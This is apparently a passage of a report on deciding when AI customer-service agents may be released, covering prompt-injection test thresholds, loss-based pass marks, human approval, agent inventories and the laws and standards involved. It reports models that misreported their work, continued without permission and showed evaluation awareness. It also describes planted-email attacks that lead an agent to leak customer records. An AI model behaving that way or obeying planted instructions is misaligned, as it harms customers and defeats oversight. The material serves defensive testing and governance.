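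The paper's own table of results contradicts the 0.80 it reports for the evaluation score alone, a low figure that would otherwise be a strong argument for the wider index. Every configuration that failed had an evaluation score of about 52 or less, and every one that passed had at least 96, so the evaluation score alone separates them perfectly. The table also doesn't support the paper's claim that hard blocks raised the index's own result from 0.97 to 0.98. All six blocked configurations in the table already had an index below 57, so the cap of 64 changed none of their scores.

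Two of the three configurations rated "ready with caveats" failed. One had an index of 80 despite an evaluation score of 52, because its other three scores were 92 or 93. A team could therefore raise its index by improving its documentation instead of its agent. Bousetouane also works for the company behind the software that calculates the index. The customer-service company would do better to borrow the idea of hard blocks and make the attack result a separate condition that good documentation cannot offset.

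### A limit based on tolerable loss

A limit of 5% or 20% is a round number that may have little to do with the harm an attack would cause. A company can instead work backwards from the loss it is willing to accept:

expected monthly loss = attacks per month × success probability × loss per success

Suppose the customer-service company expects five attacks a month, estimates that each success would cost $40,000, and will accept an expected loss of $1,000 a month. The highest acceptable success probability is

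$1,000 ÷ (5 × $40,000) = 0.5%

The agent fails because, at a true rate of 2.6%, the expected loss would be $5,200 a month. At the 5% rate that *Control 2.20* allows in its strictest zone, the expected loss would be $10,000 a month.

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 0.5%, the company would need about 600 attempts without a success, twice as many as it made. If one attempt succeeded, it would need about 950 in total.

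An expected loss of $1,000 a month can consist of rare but much larger losses. With five attacks a month and a success rate of 0.5%, the company would lose $40,000 about once every 40 months, and the chance of at least one such loss in a given year is about 26%. A company that could not absorb a $40,000 loss at once needs a lower limit. The estimate should also include the harm to customers, who may suffer far more from a leaked home address than the company pays in compensation.

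### Release under conditions

The company can also make successful attacks less costly. Suppose staff must approve every outgoing message and catch nine out of ten wrongful disclosures. A successful attack on the agent then costs $4,000 on average, and the acceptable success rate rises to 5%.

| Human approval | Average loss per success | Highest acceptable success rate | Result with an upper bound of 2.6% |
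|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | 0.5% | Fails |
| Staff catch half of wrongful disclosures | $20,000 | 1% | Fails |
| Staff catch nine in ten | $4,000 | 5% | Passes |

The agent passes only if staff catch at least 81% of wrongful disclosures, and the Frontier Model Forum has warned that people who approve one request after another may stop reading. The company can measure how attentive staff are by occasionally putting a draft with an invented customer's details in the queue. It must also avoid counting the approval step twice. If the testers count only messages that staff let through, the success rate already reflects that step, and the loss per success is still $40,000.

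The scenario with a 30% success rate fails even with approval. If all five monthly attacks used it, the expected loss would be $6,000. The company could tolerate the weakness only if fewer than one attack in six used it, but attackers who discover it will use it every time. The attacker in this scenario uses a delivery note, so the company could stop the lookup tool from returning delivery notes, which would block that route in every scenario.

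The company then needs to run a new test rather than recalculate the success rate from the remaining attempts, because discarding the successful attacks always leaves a rate of zero. Showing that the rate for one scenario is below 5% takes about 60 attempts without a success, or about 1,800 for all 30 scenarios. Most companies would probably accept less certainty about scenarios in which no attack has succeeded than about one in which an attack has.

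A company can also release an agent to a few users first. OpenAI planned to give only a group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, and to widen access later for defensive work. The customer-service company could let its agent answer 2% of customers, but it would also have to limit the agent's database access to those customers' records. Otherwise an attacker in the trial group could obtain anyone's record.

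A trial without incidents would be weak evidence of security. If the five monthly attacks were spread evenly across customers, the trial group would account for about one attack every ten months. The trial is better for finding ordinary mistakes, such as wrong delivery dates.

The company could also release the agent in read-only mode, where it can read email and look up records but cannot send messages or change anything. Staff would copy its drafts into their own replies. This removes the easiest way to get data out, but EchoLeak did not need an email tool, so read-only mode also has to block outgoing web requests.

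### Why attack frequencies are hard to guess

The company made up its figure of five attacks a month. If the true number is 50, the limit without human approval falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and showing that the agent meets it takes about 6,000 attempts without a success. Security logs are of limited help because they contain only detected attacks.

The frequency of attacks also depends on the agent's weaknesses. An attacker who obtains one record will probably write again, and others may copy the method. An estimate from a quiet period is therefore likely to be too low after an attack succeeds, when the company most needs an accurate one.

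It is also unclear what counts as an attack. If the company means five attackers who each send 20 emails, the agent faces 100 attempts a month. The limit per email is then about 0.025%, and showing that the agent meets it takes about 12,000 test attempts.

The company can calculate how many attacks would change the decision instead of defending its guess. With human approval and a success rate of 2.6%, the expected loss reaches $1,000 at 9.6 attacks a month. The company can record this threshold in the release decision and reconsider if it detects ten attacks in a month. It might choose a lower number, since some attacks go undetected.

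The loss per successful attack is uncertain too, because an attacker might take one record or thousands. But if the database limits the agent to a fixed number of lookups per email, the company knows the most that one message can expose and doesn't have to estimate it.

### Going through the gate

Microsoft has the development team submit its test results to a security review team before the agent moves from a trial environment into production. For the customer-service agent, the submission would include the exact configuration, the success rate for each scenario, the logs, and a list of what the testers did not try.

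Developers who test their own agent have an interest in the result. Under *Control 2.20*, the person who runs the tests cannot also be the agent's owner or author, unless someone from the AI governance team co-signs. The test software calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of each results file, and the firm copies the files to storage that nobody can overwrite. If a file later produces the same fingerprint, nobody has altered it. But a matching fingerprint does not show that the test was good, and *Control 2.20* warns that no single round of testing proves an agent safe.

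The security reviewers check whether the test followed the rules and whether the agent met its threshold. Someone else should decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The head of customer service owns the agent, but she benefits from releasing it because it saves her staff time. The company might let her accept small risks and require a signature from its head of risk for larger ones.

A test that cannot run should count as a failure. *Control 2.20* requires the release software to block an agent if the test software reports an error. An agent that is offline discloses nothing, so it would appear to resist every attack. *Control 2.20* therefore has the test software send the question "What is 2+2?" before the attacks begin and require a reply of at least five characters that includes something like a number. An agent that answered only "4" would fail, but at worst this would cause a delay.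 The customer-service company could use a more realistic check, such as asking about a late order and looking for the right delivery date.

Blocking deployment when a test hits an error can be inconvenient. If the test software breaks on the day a vendor withdraws the agent's model, the company can neither keep the old version nor approve a new one. It needs a fallback that does not depend on the test, such as having staff answer the inbox.

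When testers find a serious flaw, Microsoft recommends blocking the agent until the developers have fixed it and rerun the scan. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example, although it concerns biological misuse, not prompt injection. SecureBio, an outside testing organisation, received access to the model on 26 October 2026 and reported its first findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading safety screening. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the one without classifiers refused every request in that test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

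The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness in the model. Testers should likewise check the customer-service agent with its filters switched off. They should also confirm any repair with attacks the developers have not seen, because a developer can fix the particular requests in a test without fixing the underlying flaw.

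Whoever accepts the residual risk should sign a statement that lists the configuration, the test result, the conditions of release and an expiry date. For example, the head of risk might accept an expected loss of up to $1,000 a month for six months, provided that staff approve every message and the lookup tool does not return delivery notes. If someone then switches off the approval step to save time, the acceptable attack success rate drops from 5% back to 0.5%, and the signed acceptance no longer applies.

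A waiver allows an agent to be used even though it has failed a condition. US federal agencies can grant waivers for some high-impact uses. *Control 2.20* treats a critical failure as a breach if it stays open for more than 24 hours without a compensating control (another measure that reduces the risk). Overdue findings also need a signed acceptance of the risk. Managers may renew waivers indefinitely. The company can prevent this by making the agent's database access expire with the waiver, and by reporting the number of waivers next to the number of agents that passed.

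### How the inventory triggers a retest

The gate begins when someone requests database access for a new agent and the company creates an inventory entry marked "not approved". The database denies the agent access until the status changes. After the decision, the entry stores the approved configuration, the threshold and how the company calculated it, the location of the test evidence, the name of the person who signed, and any conditions or waivers with their end dates.

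Software can then compare the running agent with its approved configuration. The customer-service agent's August test covered revision 12 of its instructions. With this check, the approval would have lapsed automatically when revision 13 went live. Microsoft's Foundry Control Plane offers something similar. It lists agents that have not passed the required scans and lets administrators deal with them in bulk.

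*Control 2.20* requires the gate to run again each time the firm deploys a new release of an agent, however recent the last test. A smaller company that can't afford a full test every time someone corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions could scale the test to the size of the change.

| What changes | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Model or model version | Repeats the full test, because any behaviour may have changed |
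| Standing instructions | Repeats the fixed list of attacks and the weakest scenarios, then the full test if results differ |
| Tools or permissions | Recalculates the loss per success and the threshold, and adds scenarios for the new abilities |
| Data within reach | Recalculates the loss per success and plants new markers |
| Sources of untrusted content | Tests every attack goal through the new source |
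| Human approval or another condition of release | Withdraws approval until someone makes a new decision |
| Nothing in the entry, but researchers publish a new attack | Tries the new technique on the current version |
| Nothing in the entry, but the set interval has passed | Repeats the full test with some new attacks |

Changes to instructions deserve more attention than they usually get. In a larger set of 10,000 adversarial turns, Bousetouane compared the same models in weak and well-designed contexts. The medium-sized model's failure rate fell from 49.8% to 0.5%, while the smallest model's fell from 98.4% to 52.1%. The two contexts differed in their instructions, tool definitions and guardrails, so the study cannot show which of these mattered. Still, the results show that an agent's behaviour can change greatly while its model stays the same, and a company that retested only after model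 updates would miss such changes.

The last two rows of the table exist because some changes are never recorded in the inventory. A vendor may alter a model without changing its name, or attackers may find a new technique. *Control 2.20* counts a monthly test as on time if it happens within 35 days, so a firm that relied only on the schedule could run a changed agent for five weeks before testing it.

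### How developers decide

Large AI developers set thresholds in published safety frameworks, which mostly concern catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. The frameworks typically require the developer to have safeguards of a certain strength if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability.

Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. The weakest part of the if-then rule was the "then" half, which specifies the required safeguards. None of the developers set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. OpenAI did best on qualitative standards because it named three aims: resisting jailbreaks, monitoring use, and restricting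 some access to trusted users.

No developer proved in its framework that its safeguards against misuse would meet its own standard. Six developers shared the highest score on this criterion, 25%. Commitments to stop if safeguards were inadequate were also weak, with four developers scoring 50% and most of the others 25% or less. Stelling and colleagues assessed what the frameworks promise, so a developer may do more in practice. They scored the versions available in 2025, so later revisions could score differently.

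A capability threshold does not necessarily prevent a release. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity, Critical, applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new attack on such a system given only a general goal. Under its rules, OpenAI should halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at this level in October 2026, with the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also said that Terra held up well in tests of prompt injection. A company deciding whether to let Terra read its email would need to know how many attacks were attempted in those tests and how often they succeeded.

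A month earlier, OpenAI had decided against releasing a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also exceeded its authority more often, continuing with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

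Both problems can occur without an attacker, so they are not prompt injection. The customer-service agent could resist all 300 planted emails and still issue a refund nobody had requested, or report sending a reply it had not sent. The company's gate therefore needs separate tests for these failures, with results taken from the logs rather than the agent's own account.

The decision combined two kinds of threshold, a comparison with the previous version and a standard Jain called the "bar". Jain gave no figure for the bar, so outsiders cannot tell how far below it the model fell. Jain did describe a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but a model that keeps going is also more likely to go too far. A developer that measured only completed tasks would have seen an improvement.

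OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after it had scrapped the earlier release to establish stronger safeguards (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) states that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This is a form of the dishonest reporting for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI evidently does not require each model to match the last on every measure, and may have judged this decline small enough to accept.

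The blogger thezvi argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that even a score equal to the predecessor's is a bad sign, because tests become more misleading as models improve and the tasks they take on become harder. The system card offers some support for this, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (appearing to recognise that it was being tested) than GPT-6 Astra. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could match its predecessor's score and still behave worse in use.

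## Which laws and standards require tests, inventories or both

None of the main laws and standards on AI security specifies how many attacks an agent may fail to resist, so the customer-service company has to set its own threshold, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Astra. Several of these laws and standards require testing or an inventory, but the clearest calls for adversarial testing are voluntary or apply to the language model instead of the agent.

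The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, sets separate duties for high-risk systems and for the most powerful models. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) led to a technical standard, EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. In May 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been adapting its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI agents. OSFI, which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, wrote Guideline E-23 on the models they use.

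| Instrument | Whom it covers | Mandatory? | Inventory or registration? | Adversarial testing before release? | Pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers, who build a system or market it as their own | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Registration of most listed uses in an EU database | Testing and resistance to attack, but no named method | None; the provider sets thresholds in advance |
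| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model developers | Yes, since August 2025 | Notice to the European Commission, which publishes a list | Yes, of the model | None |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Developers, system operators and data custodians | No | Inventory of AI assets | Security testing, with the method left open | None |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | No | An identity for each agent | Testing of the agent before deployment | None |
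| Five-country guidance | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | No | Registry, compared with the agents actually running | Yes | None |
| NIST's control catalogue | US federal systems; others by choice | For federal systems | Yes, at every impact level | Penetration testing at the highest impact level | None |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated banks and insurers in Canada | Supervisory expectation from May 2027 | Yes, of models | Independent review, without a separate rule on attacks | None; the institution sets its own standards |

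### High-risk systems in the EU

The customer-service agent's purpose determines whether the AI Act requires adversarial testing of it. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or access to public benefits. Answering questions about late orders is not on the list. The agent's permission to read every customer's home address and send email unsupervised does not make it high-risk.

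Suppose the company extends the agent to assess customers' creditworthiness and decide who may pay in instalments. Annex III lists that purpose. Because the company built the agent, it is the provider and has the provider's duties. Article 9 requires it to test the agent before release, against metrics and thresholds it has already defined. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

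The European Commission's *Article 15*, an official explanation of the rule, lists poisoned training data, adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause errors) and confidentiality breaches among the attacks providers should guard against. It does not list prompt injection, but the rule also covers outsiders who exploit a weakness to alter a system's output, which includes planting an email that makes an agent disclose a record.

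A provider can hardly show that an agent resists attacks without attacking it, but the EU AI Act doesn't specify which attacks to try or how many times. A provider could test an agent with twenty politely worded attack emails, accept that half of them succeed, and argue that both the test and the pass mark were appropriate. In most Annex III cases, the provider would make that judgement itself, without an outside assessor. The 2026 amendments mention agentic AI in a list of codes for the technologies that outside assessors are competent to examine, but this adds no testing requirement.

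These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Lawmakers said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were late.

The Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date, until their design changes significantly. If the company launches its credit-scoring agent in November 2027, it can keep running it after the deadline without meeting the new duties. Agents intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but private companies have no equivalent. Replacing the agent's model would presumably count as a significant change. It is harder to say whether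 the latest of many revisions to its standing instructions would, although Bousetouane's experiments suggest that changes to an agent's context can matter as much as a change of model.

The European Union also deems a high-risk system to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and satisfies the relevant conditions there. Manufacturers under that law must both test their products' security regularly and produce a software bill of materials, which is a list of a product's components. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products placed on the market, so it would not normally apply to an agent that a company built solely for its own inbox.

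Data protection law applies to the customer-service agent even if it does no credit scoring. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company has to secure personal data and regularly test whether its security measures work. It usually also has to keep a record of how it processes personal data. The record describes purposes and categories of data, so the entry for "answering customer enquiries" might look the same before and after an agent starts handling them. The testing duty is also general, so a conventional penetration test with no planted emails might formally satisfy it. A regulator investigating a leak could still find the company's security inadequate.

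### What the EU database would show

Providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database before selling them or putting them into service. In practice, this starts in December 2027, when the rules that define high-risk systems take effect. Critical infrastructure systems go in national registers instead, and entries for law enforcement and migration systems are in a section closed to the public.

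Each public entry identifies the provider, describes the system's purpose, inputs and operating logic, and usually includes the instructions for use. Those instructions must give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, so a buyer could use the database to see which systems are registered and how they performed. Its usefulness will depend on what providers write. An attack success rate for each scenario would help a buyer plan further tests, but a statement that the system underwent robustness testing would have the same weakness as a bare "tested" field.

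The database would not replace a company's own inventory. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems, but a private company that buys a registered system does not add an entry for its own deployment. The database therefore does not show which customer records the company has connected or which staff member accepted the risk. An ordinary customer-service agent would not appear in the database because it is not high-risk.

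Some systems serve an Annex III purpose but are not classed as high-risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Their providers make this assessment themselves and still have to register the systems. The Omnibus removed two fields from these entries, the provider's summary of its reasons and the countries where the system is available. Providers must still document their assessment, and national authorities can request it. The public can therefore see which condition a provider cites for an exemption, but not its reasoning.

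According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of changes to the Act, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office would generally supervise an agent that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise an agent that a customer-service company built on the same model.

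### A tested model and an untested agent

Article 55 is the only binding rule in the table that explicitly mentions adversarial testing of AI. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause EU-wide harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must notify the Commission, evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial tests. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

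Article 55 gives the developer of the customer-service agent's model no reason to test whether a stranger can obtain one customer's address. Even if the developer ran 10,000 attacks and complied in full, those attacks would test for systemic risks, such as the model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping human control. Leaking one address would be a serious failure for the company and the customer, but not for the whole EU.

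Article 55 of the EU AI Act puts the duty to test on the company that controls the model. That company could not test an agent that another company builds on the model, because it does not have the builder's tools, data or instructions. The Frontier Model Forum divides an agent into a model, the guardrails around it, a harness and external tools, and recommends that security guidance match the layers each company controls.

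A developer might reasonably treat prompt injection as a systemic risk, since one weakness in a popular model could expose thousands of agents at once. It would then test how well the model generally resists planted instructions, which would benefit every customer. But the customer-service company would still not know whether its own agent leaks records, for the same reason that it cannot rely on a system card.

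For high-risk agents, the Act tries to address this gap by placing duties on suppliers. A company that builds a high-risk agent on someone else's model must have a written agreement with the supplier that specifies the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release the model under an open licence.

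A buyer who turns a finished agent into a high-risk system, for example by using a general assistant to assess credit applications, becomes the provider. The original supplier must disclose known limitations and failure modes and, where relevant, give technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the supplier clearly stated, for example in its terms, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A buyer should therefore check the terms before planning a test that depends on the supplier's help.

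*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. Article 55 requires a developer to protect the model and its infrastructure from cyberattack but, unlike Article 15, has no general robustness requirement. This difference matters for agents because a developer could fully protect a model's parameters from theft while the model still followed instructions in a stranger's email.

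### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK's voluntary code, NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, assigns testing to more of the companies involved. It lists asset tracking as Principle 5 and testing as Principle 9, both under secure development, and names indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software.

Under Principle 5, an organisation keeps an inventory of its AI assets and the connections between them. TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice* describes this as an inventory of AI components and notes that it applies to system operators, developers and data custodians. For the customer-service agent, the company would list the model, its instructions, the customer database and the links between them. This is closer to a component list than to a register of agents, so a company could track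 the parts of every system it knows about and still miss the script in the sales department.

Under Principle 9, developers test what they release, and system operators test the system before they deploy it, with the developer's support. The code also recommends that developers share their findings, which would give a buyer some of the information that Staufer and colleagues found missing from public documents. The customer-service company still has to run its own test, even if the developer shares its findings.

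One of the code's testing aims is to stop users from reverse-engineering the model or its training data. A test with that aim would not cover the records in a connected database.

The UK government developed the code as a basis for an international standard, and ETSI kept its structure in EN 304 223. The UK government (2025) planned to update the code to match the finished standard so that companies would not have to follow two versions. Like the code, the standard is voluntary, but a buyer can require it in a contract. Following it does not automatically prove compliance with the AI Act, because only standards that the EU has formally adopted for that purpose have that legal effect.

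### Guidance written for agents

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners contains the most direct advice on both listing agents and testing them with attacks. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, recording it in a trusted registry and linking it to an authorised role. They also recommend periodically comparing the registry with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key missing from it.

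In the company with 200 agents, this would cut off the 50 missing from the inventory, except any that run under an employee's login, and the owners of the blocked agents would have to come forward.

The agencies recommend testing an agent in a sandbox before production and red teaming it to find loopholes and unintended behaviour. They advise testers to sample several responses to the same prompt, vary the tools and surroundings, and test different levels of autonomy. One reason to vary the conditions is that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, as signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra also suggest.

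The guidance is less clear about who should do this work for a purchased agent. Its advice on sandboxes and red teaming before production appears in a section mainly for developers and vendors. Its red teaming advice for operators, the companies that run agents, appears in the section on agents already in service. But operators also have to model the threats to their own systems and introduce agents in phases, with more access only after continued evaluation, so a company would misread the guidance if it left every test before release to the vendor. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended regular red teaming and adversarial testing without dividing the work between vendors and operators in this way.

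The agencies' strictest advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data. The customer-service agent conflicts with this advice whatever its attack success rate, because it reads every customer record and sends replies without approval. To follow the guidance, the company would have to narrow the agent's access before arguing about test results. The guidance is not legally binding, so a company that finds it too cautious can depart from it.

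Singapore's framework is also voluntary and starts from a similar idea. Organisations first choose suitable uses for agents and limit their autonomy and their access to tools and data. They then make named people accountable, require human approval at significant checkpoints, and add technical controls and user training. Each agent should have an identity traceable to someone responsible for it.

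The framework recommends testing the whole agent before deployment, including whether it completes tasks, follows policy and calls its tools correctly. These tests would catch some failures that no attack reveals, such as a refund sent to the wrong customer. They would also expose a leak if the testers included planted text among the tasks. The framework does not prescribe a fixed set of attacks, so a team could measure all three accurately using only ordinary enquiries and learn very little about prompt injection.

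Singapore's framework focuses more than the five-country guidance on how people and agents share work, and less on a central registry. Giving each agent an identity makes its actions traceable, but an organisation still needs a list of those identities to know whether it has found all its agents.

### NIST's controls

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of hundreds of security and privacy controls for information systems. US federal agencies must apply it, and many companies adopt it by choice. Agencies classify each system as low, moderate or high impact according to the damage a security failure could cause, then start from a baseline of controls for that level.

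All three baselines include an inventory of system components. Only the high-impact baseline includes penetration testing, and none includes red-team exercises. An agency may add either to any system, but by default it must inventory a moderate-impact agent's components and need not test the agent by attacking it. Agencies must also assess whether their controls work, which can involve testing but not necessarily an attempt to hijack the agent. Separately, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to inventory their uses of AI.

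In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI. An overlay adapts the general catalogue to one kind of technology by selecting the relevant controls and explaining how to apply them. Two of the overlays cover agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together. An agency can use them to add AI to its existing security work instead of starting a separate programme, an approach the five-country guidance also favours.

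An overlay's effect on testing depends on which controls it selects. For the customer-service agent, an overlay could explain that the control limiting each account to the access it needs has to be applied in the database, not in the standing instructions. It could also add penetration testing for agents with access to private data, whatever their impact level. If it only repeated the existing baseline, a moderate-impact agent would have a more detailed inventory entry but still no adversarial test.

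The catalogue doesn't set a maximum attack success rate either. An assessor judges whether each control is in place and works as intended, and a senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the system. The customer-service company's gate works similarly, except that the head of risk makes the decision.

### From a list of models to validation in Canadian banks

Banks have kept lists of their models for much longer than companies have kept lists of AI agents, because an error in a credit or pricing model can cause large losses even if nobody attacks it. OSFI published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI supervises institutions against the guideline and can intervene when their risk management falls short, even though the guideline is not a statute.

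The guideline's definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. Suppose a Canadian bank wants to use the customer-service agent to answer questions about accounts. The bank first identifies the agent as a model and records it in its inventory, with an owner, a purpose and known limitations. It then rates the agent's risk based on factors such as its complexity, how much the bank relies on it and what would happen if it failed.

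That rating determines how closely the bank examines the model. Someone independent of the developers reviews whether the approach is sound and whether the model performs well enough for its intended use. The bank approves the model, controls later changes and monitors it in use. It may review the model again after a material change or poor results. Models from outside vendors go through the same process, so the bank must review a vendor's agent even if the vendor has already tested it.

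Under E-23, an inventory entry therefore leads to further work. A bank with 200 models can see which ones have a high risk rating but no completed review, and OSFI can ask why. The company with 200 agents, by contrast, had 90 untested agents in its inventory, and no rule required anyone to act on them.

If the bank never identifies an agent as a model, or rates it too low, the agent gets little or no review. The bank could also list the vendor's language model once and overlook that five departments have connected it to different databases. The reviewers would then validate one model while five agents went into service with different permissions. Listing each agent as a separate use would avoid this.

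Model validation also grew out of concern about wrong answers, so its usual methods check for them. A reviewer might check the agent's answers to 1,000 customer enquiries and find that 99% are correct, but those enquiries may not include any planted instructions. Adversarial tests can be part of validation under E-23, since an agent that anyone can hijack is unsuitable for handling bank accounts. E-23 does not separately require them, however, so the bank would have to add them to its own validation standard.

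### The missing pass mark

The rules omit a number partly on purpose, because they have to cover very different systems, and partly because existing tests are limited. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that many evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly represent real conditions, which makes it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that many agent security problems lack standardised benchmarks or adversarial testing methods.

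If a law had allowed an attack success rate of up to 20%, the agent in CAISI's experiment would have passed a test with the strongest existing attack (11%) and failed one with the strongest new attack (81%). The law would also have to specify who designs the attacks, how many attempts they get and what counts as success. Once those details were public, developers could train their models for that test, and the success rate would become less informative.

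The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to setting a pass mark. Manufacturers must assess the risks and, where applicable, place products on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. This rule is clear enough for ordinary software, where a programmer can usually repair a flaw once someone has found it. It is harder to apply to prompt injection. If David C is right that language models may never have a complete remedy, a strict reading could keep every agent that reads outside email off the market. A looser reading would count only specific attacks that work on the finished product, which would give manufacturers less reason to look for new ones.

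The AI Act and E-23 instead let the organisation set the standard. The customer-service company can therefore choose a limit that fits its own losses, but another company can choose a limit of 20% because its agent scored 18%. Article 9 of the AI Act guards against this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to define their thresholds before testing, though a regulator would need dated records to check whether they had.

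## The US federal inventory and its testing duty

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. Since April 2026, they have also had to show that they tested the most consequential ones before deployment, or stop using them. Most entries are public, so outsiders can see which systems agencies report having tested. This makes the federal inventory the best-documented case of an inventory tied to a testing requirement.

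### From a list to a duty

President Trump created the inventory in December 2020. According to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, the inventory requirement comes from section 5 of that order and from the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in 2022. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* lists the original aims as transparency, coordination between agencies and better-informed policy, none of which concerns security testing.

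Early editions of the inventory were unreliable. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them add required information and make their data follow the guidance. GAO separately told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to start checking that its submissions were accurate.

Under President Biden, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) added safeguards for AI uses in the inventory. From 2024, agencies had to apply them to any use that affected people's rights or safety, or end that use. The second Trump administration replaced those rules in April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum that OMB numbered M-25-21. The memorandum kept most of the safeguards and merged the separate labels for rights and safety risks into one, "high-impact".

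### What the high-impact label requires

A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be, for example, on public safety or on a person's privacy, job or access to government services. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects and decisions on benefits. An official can rebut the presumption in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the reason.

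Suppose a benefits agency used the customer-service agent to answer questions about late payments. The agent doesn't decide anyone's eligibility, so an official could reasonably leave it out of the high-impact class. Another official could argue that it belongs there because its output is the only basis for sending a person's record to an outside address, which significantly affects privacy. Either reading fits OMB's definition. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lists its call-centre VoiceBot as high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), so a system that answers enquiries can be high-impact.

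For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment and complete an impact assessment. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must also offer affected people human review and appeals, where appropriate, and give users and the public a way to comment.

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official must sign. Both work for the agency that wants to use the system.

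The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard by finding, in writing, that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. Any other high-impact use that lacks the safeguards has to stop. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply.

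### Testing performance or testing against attackers

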